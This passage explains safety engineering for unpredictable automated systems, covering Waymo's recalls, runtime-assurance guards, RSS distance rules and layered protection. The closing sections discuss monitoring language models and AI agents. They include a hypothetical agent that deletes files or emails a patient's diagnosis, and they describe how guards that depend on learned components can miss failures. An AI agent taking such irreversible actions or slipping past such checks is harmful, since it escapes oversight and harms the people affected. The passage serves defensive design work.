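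The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The company released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

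California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. After the DMV's decision, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

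On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy yet, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

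Without the number of freeway miles, these counts do not show whether the June software made entries into freeway construction zones rarer, but they do show that entries were still too frequent to satisfy the regulator. The restrictions were effective, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter these zones, but the evidence for lifting them was weak.

### School buses: a hazard inside the domain

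Waymo's problem with school buses occurred on ordinary streets where its cars were permitted to drive. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. As with Ariane 5, an old function became dangerous when something around it changed. The cars' software had long included a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car.

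Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, later changes may have worked better than the first correction.

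In one of the later incidents, described by the NTSB, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had stopped correctly, and the human check that was supposed to make the response safer made it worse.

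A narrower domain could have prevented this. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses usually pick up and drop off children. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The time of the January incident suggests that it had not, at least on that street. The district's proposal would have kept Waymo off the road during some of its busiest hours, but it did not depend on anyone finding the right correction.

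On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Children can run into the road on almost any street where a taxi is useful, so no restriction short of closing the service would eliminate this hazard.

### How Waymo's crash rates compare with human drivers'

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. The most detailed published comparison, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected of human drivers over the same distance, 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo has since raised its claim for serious crashes to 95%, according to Rivers.

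Kusano and colleagues estimated the human crash rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They excluded freeways, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. These steps matter because a taxi that avoids snow and country roads would compare well with a national average regardless of its software. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury than for human drivers.

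Waymo's employees wrote or helped write both studies, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. Another objection is that the average human driver is a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking.

Koopman has stressed that the mileage is too small to establish how the fleet's fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is as low as that of American drivers. That is almost five times the distance in Kusano's study. Waymo's fleet has driven much farther since, but on a series of software releases, one of which introduced the school-bus fault.

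The lower injury rate on city streets is probably real, since only a very large bias in the method could produce a gap of this size. But we can learn little from it about the recalls, because the 2025 study excludes freeways, and crash statistics omit cars that enter roadworks or pass school buses without hitting anyone. Such events are hazardous but have not yet led to a loss, like the air tank at 15 bar.

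### Changing surroundings and pressure to expand

Even a well-chosen domain goes out of date. Workers move cones overnight, just as the catalyst's composition changed at Shell Moerdijk while the old test results stayed in use. One answer is for people to announce changes so that cars do not have to detect them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone, which driverless cars must leave and may not enter. This is a form of envelopment, with officials adapting the environment to the machine. A similar system would help with planned closures for roadworks, but only if crews reported where they had actually put the cones. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing a domain into much smaller ones, called micro-ODDs, to reduce the trust placed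 in perception.

Commercial pressure pushes companies to loosen these restrictions, since they can see the income they lose on excluded roads but not the accidents that the exclusions prevent. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) describes freeway rides as a way to compete better with taxis and ride-hailing companies. Nine days after the launch, the DMV approved a larger domain in California, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Waymo's recalls in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars, and its recalls less than a year later covered 4,488.

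Expanding the operating environment could also improve safety. If a driverless taxi stays off the freeway, a person may drive the passenger instead, and the restriction could cause injuries if people crash more often than the taxi would. This argument holds only if the taxi is safer than human drivers on the freeway, as it is on city streets, and the city data cannot establish that.

Better evidence for reopening a road would be a count of how often the cars met the hazard and handled it correctly. By the rule for failure-free tests, the cars would have to meet about 3,000 closed lanes without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. KQED reports that California's order covers freeway testing as well as passenger service. Waymo would therefore have to collect those encounters in other states, on closed tracks or in simulation, and show that they resemble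 roadworks on Californian freeways.

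## How can a simple guard bound what an unpredictable component does?

Even in a well-chosen operating environment, a learned component will sometimes produce a dangerous action. Engineers can limit the consequences with a *guard*, a separate and usually simpler component that checks actions while the system runs and overrides unsafe ones. The air tank's relief valve is a mechanical guard. It opens at 10 bar regardless of why the pressure rose, so an engineer can rely on it without understanding the computer that runs the compressor. Engineers call the software version of this idea *runtime assurance*.

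### How runtime assurance works

A main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, and a checker tests it against a safety condition. If the command passes, it goes to the motors or brakes unchanged, and if it fails, a simpler fallback controller takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the checker does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can change the main controller without verifying the checker again.

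The safety condition has to cover what could happen next as well as the current state. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The checker therefore has to determine whether the fallback could still prevent a collision after the car executes the proposed command.

Suppose a vehicle can slow down by 3 metres per second every second (3 m/s²) and receives a new command every tenth of a second. It is 25 metres from a wall and moving at 11.8 m/s when the network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 m/s².

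- After a tenth of a second, the vehicle would be moving at 12.1 m/s, 23.8 metres from the wall.
- Stopping from 12.1 m/s takes 12.1² / (2 × 3) = 24.4 metres.

If the vehicle followed the command, it could no longer stop in time, so the checker rejects the command and the fallback system applies the brakes. From 11.8 m/s the vehicle needs 23.2 metres to stop, which leaves almost 2 metres to spare.

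A guard that switches completely between two controllers can be abrupt, and near the limit it may switch back and forth many times a second. Some designs therefore keep the fallback controller active until a separate release condition is met. Others use the safe command closest to the proposed one. In the example, holding a steady 11.8 m/s for another tenth of a second would leave 23.8 metres to stop in, and stopping would take 23.2 metres, so a guard of this second kind would not have to brake yet.

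For complicated machines, engineers often cannot find a formula for the safe states. The checker can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre before each command and test whether it ends somewhere safe. This takes more computing during operation, and the simulation gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Either way, the guarantee covers only a mathematical model of the vehicle. If a wet surface cuts braking to 2 m/s², stopping from 11.8 m/s takes 35 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall even though the guard worked as designed.

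### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Danbing Seto and colleagues described this arrangement in 1998 as the *Simplex architecture*, a way to upgrade control software safely while it is running. In 2001 Lui Sha summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 already used a form of it. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the aircraft runs a sophisticated main controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

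ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), known as F3269, made the idea an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. It is based on the premise that some functions are too complex to verify by conventional methods such as DO-178C. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It lets manufacturers use components whose source code they cannot obtain, and is intended to let them upgrade the complex function after approval with little new certification work.

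Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped to write the revised design, which they describe in *ASTM F3269*. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which controller's commands to use, and a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the guard has to meet the strictest level, even if the neural network it guards meets none.

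The standard also requires designers to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it for every condition in which the complex function operates. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition, so the operating domain depends partly on what the guard can do.

In one of the standard's examples, the German Aerospace Center uses a geofence for a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If the drone crosses the boundary, the guard ends the flight so that it cannot reach a populated area. Losing the aircraft is an acceptable fallback because nobody is on board or underneath. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) report that NASA has published its own guidelines on runtime assurance, and that Simplex is emerging as a way to allow AI in aircraft operations.

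### Results from flights and test missions

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings in the cockpit and an instructor's radio calls had no effect. A guard called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

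The main controller in this case was a person, but the guard would work the same way if a neural network were flying. Auto GCAS also had an easy perception problem, because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, which doesn't move.

Flying among obstacles is harder. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone flown by a learned controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one test mission without a guard and 20 of 36 with one. Repeat runs gave 6 and 19. In a larger set of 180 missions, the guard intervened nearly seven times per mission on average.

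The guard nearly tripled the success rate, but 16 of the 36 attempts still failed. Blocking a bad command does not make the controller able to finish its task. Under the first edition of the ASTM standard, repeated interventions in one mission may indicate that the complex function is performing badly, and by that measure this controller was not ready for use.

Researchers have also flown guarded neural networks on real drones that imitate the movement of spacecraft. According to *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the guard enforced several limits on position and speed and handled real disturbances.

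### A rule for following distance

A guard for a car needs a condition that covers other traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which defines a safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. The gap must be large enough that the rear car can avoid a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

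d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | To be calculated |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 10 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | Braking that the rear car is sure to achieve | 4 m/s² |
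| B | Hardest braking the front car might manage | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating when the front car brakes. During the half-second response time it travels 7.5 + 0.375 = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 m/s. It then takes 16.5² / 8 = 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 10² / 16 = 6.25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 7.9 + 34.0 − 6.25, or about 36 metres.

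When the gap is smaller than this, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response", in this case braking at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the aim is to prove mathematically that the cars do not collide if they obey the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a similar rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, under which both share responsibility for stopping. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that RSS assumes the worst case and so does not have to guess what other drivers intend. RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, since a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent someone from hitting it from behind.

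The theorem also depends on its inputs. If a wet road reduces the rear car's assured braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 36 to 47 metres. If the perception system overestimates the front car's speed as 15 m/s, the formula gives 28 metres, about 8 metres too short. If the perception system misses the front car altogether, the guard has no gap to check, so it approves a command to accelerate into that car.

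### Guards that engineers can and cannot assure

Bloomfield and Rushby explain this weakness by dividing a system's model of the world into a *local model*, which records where things are now, and a *domain model*, which describes how they move and interact. The RSS formula belongs to the domain model. People wrote it, and other people can check it. But in a self-driving car, the positions and speeds in the local model usually come from neural networks.

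A system is *assuredly guarded* if engineers can establish by conventional methods that its guard works, including the guard's perception. The geofenced drone qualifies because an ordinary navigation system supplies its position. A system is *unassuredly guarded* if its guard relies on learned perception, even if engineers have carefully verified the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs, including these four.

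| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A backup guard with its own simple sensors | Yes | Its interventions may be frequent and abrupt |
| An action guard, such as RSS, that uses the main system's local model | No | It misses whatever the main system misses |
| Both guards together | Yes, because of the backup | If perception fails, everything depends on the backup |
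| Both guards, with two different learned perception systems feeding one local model | Yes, because of the backup | The benefit of the second perception system is hard to measure |

For a car, the backup guard might be a radar that triggers emergency braking when something solid is ahead. The "Yes" in the table therefore covers only the hazards that such a guard can detect and handle. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. On a more hopeful view, a guard does not have to understand every kind of accident, because at the last second a car can only brake or swerve, but the guard still has to detect the danger and choose correctly between the two.

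The action guard can make emergency braking rarer. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. An action guard that treats every unidentified object as solid could have changed lanes earlier. To do so, it needs a more cautious interpretation of the scene than the main system's.

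Giving the guard separate perception might help, but two local models can disagree and cause false alarms. Merging them can introduce new errors, such as the unstable labels before the Uber collision. In a related approach, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception and lets the learned and safety systems cooperate.

A system can also check its perception against its own predictions. If a car it has been tracking suddenly disappears, an undetected white truck may have moved in front of it. The software can add a possible truck to its local model and slow down. This helps with objects that vanish, but not with a stationary car that the sensors never picked out from the background.

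### Layers of protection

Nuclear power plants usually have three layers of protection. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If conditions approach the edge of the normal range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps the plant running. If a critical measurement still passes its limit, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

The safety case depends mainly on the shutdown system, which engineers build and check to the highest standard. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which is useful because they are disruptive and expensive. Suppose the control system lets the plant drift out of range ten times a year and the limitation system corrects nine of those cases. The shutdown system then has to act once a year instead of ten times. If it fails once in 10,000 demands, uncontrolled events would occur on average once in 10,000 years instead of once in 1,000.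 This assumes that the cases the limitation system misses are no harder for the shutdown system than the ones it corrects, but they may be.

The same caution applies to any two layers. The experiments with separately written programs found that their failures were not independent, and a scene that causes one perception system to fail may well cause another to fail. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But if just 1% of each system's failures came from scenes that cause both to fail, they would fail together about once in a million demands. As with the two relief valves, the small shared cause would account for nearly all the joint failures.

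A very simple guard allows a better argument. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a guard's design has no faults at all. In the worst case, a guard with a fault fails every time the main system does. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, the probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

This calculation does not assume that failures are independent. It covers only design faults, so engineers have to account separately for broken sensors and wires. They could justify 99% confidence in a short program that compares a position with a boundary, but not in a neural network that detects pedestrians.

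A single guard may be too crude to suit every kind of road. Bloomfield and Rushby would give each *micro-ODD*, a small part of the operating domain, its own suitable guard. In slow traffic, radar with emergency braking may be enough. On an open highway, cameras with conventional image processing could see farther ahead, so the guard could slow the car earlier. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

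This could reduce both false alarms and harsh braking, but the detector then becomes critical. If it selects the highway guard when the car has reached a queue, the guard the car needs may be switched off. The detector's task seems rather simple to Bloomfield and Rushby, but Waymo's trouble recognising closed freeway lanes is a reason to doubt that every boundary is easy to detect.

### False alarms and other costs

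A guard that checks a vehicle ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the guard intervenes unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving. If a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, the guard produces about 360 false alarms for each real emergency. As with the train door's camera, reducing false alarms means missing more real dangers.

The right balance depends on the machine. A lift door that reopens needlessly is a small nuisance, but one that closes on a person can injure them. In the F-16, an unnecessary manoeuvre could ruin a mission, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began to recover when they felt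 they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the guard should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Guards can also create hazards. If the F-16's navigation system misreported which way was up, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The guard therefore checks the systems it relies on and does not activate if one has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. A car that makes an emergency stop in front of a lorry may be hit from behind. Hobbs and colleagues add that every guard adds parts that can fail and places where an attacker can interfere. They advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

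Engineers also cannot design the main controller entirely separately from its guard, even though the guard's independence is much of its appeal. If a self-driving car's best manoeuvre would trigger emergency braking, the controller has to account for that and select a worse one.

Some machines have no obvious safe state. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but its guard may be able to make it circle clear of terrain and other traffic. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs low, so someone still has to find a way to land it. A spacecraft's guard may be able to choose a safe orbit.

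Proving in advance that a safe fallback will always work may be too difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid this by checking the fallback's plan during operation. The system keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if a new one fails. With this method, they proved that neural networks would prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof requires an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

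### Checking text and open-ended tasks

A following distance has a unit, a formula and a limit, but most text has no comparable measure. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters for patients. An ordinary program can compare every drug and dose in the letter with the patient's chart and hold back the letter if they differ. This check is useful. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the speech-to-text system Whisper can add invented phrases to its transcripts, which can lead to wrong drug lists in medical records. The program cannot tell as easily whether "rest for a few days" is good advice for this patient, or whether the letter leaves out an important warning.

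The right answer may also depend on facts outside the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite an essay, which can be worded the same way whether the user is improving their English or hiding plagiarism. A guard that tries to infer the purpose has to interpret language and context, which usually requires another learned model. The guard then has the same weakness as an RSS guard with learned perception.

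Safety rules trained into the language model are even less independent. If the model misinterprets a question, it applies the rules to that misinterpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such rules can help, but recommend external checks built for the application. A second language model can serve as an external check, although the two may make the same mistakes. A human reviewer may notice different errors, but people tend to approve the output of a system that is usually right.

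Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A program can test whether a timetable puts two trains on the same track, and a proof checker can confirm a language model's proof regardless of how the model found it. A bank could have its system explain a refusal in a form such as "we would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher", then use a program to compare the explanation with the bank's policy. The explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision, but the program can still reject one that contradicts the policy. Such checks stop working when a design is too unusual for the tool. For example, a simulator built for symmetrical aircraft may give no useful answer about an asymmetrical one.

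Tasks with many steps are harder to guard, because each step can be harmless while the whole sequence is not. An AI agent that tidies a company's files might move a folder, change who can read it and later delete what looks like a duplicate. A guard can sometimes use the same condition as for the vehicle near the wall, and allow an action only if the system can still recover afterwards. For example, it could require a backup before every deletion, and people could write and verify that rule without predicting what the agent will do. But an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis cannot be undone once the recipient has read it. The guard could block every message to outsiders, which would make the agent far less useful, or it could judge each message first, which again requires a component that understands language.
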